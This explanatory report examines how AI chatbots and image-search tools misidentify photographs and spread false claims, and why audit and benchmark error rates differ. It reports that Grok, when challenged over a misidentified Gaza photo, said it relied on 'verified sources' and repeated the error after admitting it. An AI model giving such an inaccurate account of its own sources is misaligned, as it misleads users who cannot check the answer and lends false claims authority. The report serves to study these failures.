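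The closest figure to a rate comes from an earlier Tow Center test of eight search tools on text, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that one of the tools, Grok-3 Search, cited news sources inaccurately 94% of the time. An inaccurate citation can still lead to a real article, so this figure doesn't measure how often the tool invented sources.

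### Misidentified photographs from Gaza

In the summer of 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, about photographs of hungry children in Gaza. One showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City on August 2, 2025. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. When a user objected, it replied that it relied on "verified sources". It later acknowledged the error, but the news agency AFP (2025), whose photographer took the picture, found that Grok was answering "Yemen" again the next day.

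Grok wrongly identified the girl in this picture as Amal Hussain, a real child whose photograph *The New York Times* published in 2018. Accurate articles about Amal exist, but they don't support the claim that this picture shows her. It is unclear from Grok's reply which sources, if any, it consulted.

A second photograph showed a girl at a food distribution point in Gaza City, but Grok described her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group near Sinjar, Iraq, on August 10, 2014. The European Broadcasting Union's *The Gaza hunger crisis* cites an investigation by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that confirmed the Gaza location. A Reuters photographer took pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, including one of a girl of similar age and appearance, but AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of an Australian news agency, found none that matched.

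In the second case, Grok named the wrong event, and nobody found a source from that event that contained the picture.

The German broadcaster DW also found several false or misleading claims by Grok about such pictures. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) describes an Associated Press photograph from July 2025 that Grok placed in Yemen in 2016. These cases show that the failure recurred with different photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because the fact-checkers looked at pictures that people were already arguing about.

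The case reports do provide direct evidence of harm. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* recounts that people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker, of spreading disinformation after he posted the photograph of Mariam Dawwas. Many users repeated Grok's answer about the girl at the food distribution point, and others cited its replies as proof that the Associated Press picture was old. Some of them may have doubted the photographs anyway, so the cases don't show how many people changed their minds because of Grok.

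Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes an error by Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a picture. The British fact-checking charity searched with a still from a viral video that supposedly showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover, England, but appears to show a beach in Goa, India. The AI-written summary placed the crowd on "Dover Beach, a pebble beach on the coast of England".

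The answer repeats the false caption, so the search may well have found the right footage with that caption attached. If so, the identification was correct and the error came from the source, as it does when an answer repeats a misprinted date. Here, however, the picture itself might have given the system a reason to doubt the caption.

Correct facts can also make a fake picture more convincing. After a stabbing on a train near Huntingdon, England, Full Fact searched Google Lens with a fake image of the attack. One AI summary described the image as a scene from the incident and gave otherwise correct details of what happened.

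### Full Fact's August 2026 audit

In its largest audit of this kind, Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about fake images, miscaptioned videos and false claims circulating online. It already had evidence for the right answers, and it questioned the models both before and after publishing its own articles on the same material. One item was a picture of a broken window in a Ryanair cabin. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that the picture doesn't match real photographs of the damage.

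The audit lists 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. They are of several kinds, as these examples show.

| Kind of error | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a fake as real | An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 |
| Wrong place | Placing a fire in Glasgow in Tel Aviv | Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 |
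| Wrong date | Mistaking a march in September 2025 for one in May 2026 | All three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 |
| Calling real footage AI-generated | A market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| False claim without a picture | Denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York | Grok 4 |

The figure 39 is the number of entries in a list, and one entry can cover wrong answers from four models. Some entries don't involve images. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the audit shows that these failures happen, sometimes with several models at once, but not how often.

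The drop from 33 errors to 6 might suggest that publishing a fact check helps. This is plausible, because there may be no reliable page to find before publication. Experts at the Digital Forensic Research Lab made a similar point to Euronews (2025) about chatbots that depend on media reports during fast-moving crises. But nobody can calculate the size of the improvement without the number of questions in each round.

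Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. Grok 4, for example, still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant after Full Fact had written about it. Either its search missed the article or the article didn't change the answer, and the audit can't show which.

It is also unclear whether the models received the pictures. Full Fact used the developers' programming interfaces, not the consumer apps, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of image files. If a model's tools didn't load the linked picture, its answer doesn't show whether it can recognise a fake. Such an answer is still a failure, because people do paste links into chatbots and a model that can't open a picture should report that, but the error is closer to describing a missing image than to misreading one.

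Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published two days later. NPR, the American public radio network, tested them with false stories documented by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and NPR asked the chatbots, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" NPR concluded that they did "surprisingly well".

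NPR asked all its questions in text. A question about a monastery in Ukraine already contains the words to search for, but a picture of a fire has to be identified first. This may partly explain why NPR's results differed from Full Fact's, although the two tests also covered different products and topics.

### Users who can't check the answer

A blind person who asks an app to read a medicine label can't check the answer by looking at the photograph, and may not find out that the photograph was blurred or never uploaded. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they verify such answers. The participants experimented with the tools, used non-visual skills, compared one device with another, and chose when to involve a sighted person. Interviews like these are good evidence of how people cope with errors, but they don't measure how many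 errors go unnoticed.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), Chen, Iyer and Pavel tested a prototype that gave 15 blind and low-vision participants several AI descriptions of the same image and pointed out the differences. Participants identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as often as with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred having the variations.

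The prototype, like semantic entropy, can't reveal an error that every description repeats, such as a wrong dosage. The participants also considered the descriptions less reliable overall, which helps only if they mostly lost trust in the incorrect ones.

Clinicians have the expertise to notice some errors. In a small 2025 survey by Kim and colleagues, with 70 respondents, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations from AI models. No whole number of people out of 70 gives 91.8%, so some respondents probably skipped the question. The survey wasn't limited to questions about images.

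The figure also measures whether clinicians had ever met a hallucination, which is very different from how often models produce them. Suppose that one answer in 200 contains a hallucination that a clinician would notice. The chance of meeting at least one in 500 answers is

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%.$$

A model with a rate of one in 200 could therefore produce the survey's result among clinicians who had read 500 answers each.

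### Why audit rates and benchmark rates don't match

Auditors look for questions that are likely to produce false answers. Full Fact used material that had already misled people online, and NewsGuard deliberately includes leading questions and prompts that imitate propagandists. Critics object that these prompts provoke falsehoods, but NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some real users have assumptions or agendas. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but their share of the audit need not match their share of real use.

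The effect on the error rate can be enormous. Suppose that 1% of the pictures people ask about are viral fakes, and that a chatbot is wrong about 80% of those and 2% of the rest. An audit of viral fakes would find an error rate of 80%, while the rate across all questions would be

$$0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 2.8\%.$$

Benchmarks don't show how often models hallucinate in everyday use either, because their builders also select the questions, often for difficulty. But on a benchmark, every model gets the same questions and its answers are scored by the same rule.

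Audits often have to decide how to mark answers that are partly right. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, NPR asked chatbots about an image that supposedly showed the fighting. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that it didn't, but attributed it to other military operations. Claude answered that it couldn't authenticate the image. All three answers fail by the Tow Center's standard, but the first two were enough for a user who only wanted to know whether the image showed the current war, and Claude's contained no false claim.

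The product may also change during the audit. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the Tow Center had finished its test with o4-mini-high, so the center ran the queries again with the new model. It didn't include the free version of Grok 4 that appeared the same month. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 text questions every day for ten weeks and found that some answers changed. The web changes too, so a later answer may be better only because someone has since published a correction.

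Answers also vary with the language of the question. In Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, Grok was asked about a war video in English and described it as Iranian strikes on Israel, giving a date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, and an audit in one language would have recorded only one of them.

Even two audits by closely connected teams can be hard to compare. In October 2025, the EBU and BBC published a study of AI answers to text questions about the news, building on an earlier BBC study. They warned against directly comparing the new results, which covered many publishers, with those of the first study. For the BBC alone, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

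Case reports leave out the failures that nobody notices. The Gaza photographs were well documented because many people were arguing about them and the photographers' agencies could prove their origin. A wrong date for a holiday snapshot, or a wrong description that one blind person hears and acts on, is unlikely to lead to a fact check. Correct answers rarely make the news either, so the number of published mistakes can't be used to estimate an error rate.

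Measuring how often these systems hallucinate in everyday use would require a random sample of real conversations, including the images and any sources the system retrieved, and people to check each claim in the answers. Developers may have such records, but users' photographs are often private, and many contain too little information for an outsider to determine the right answer.
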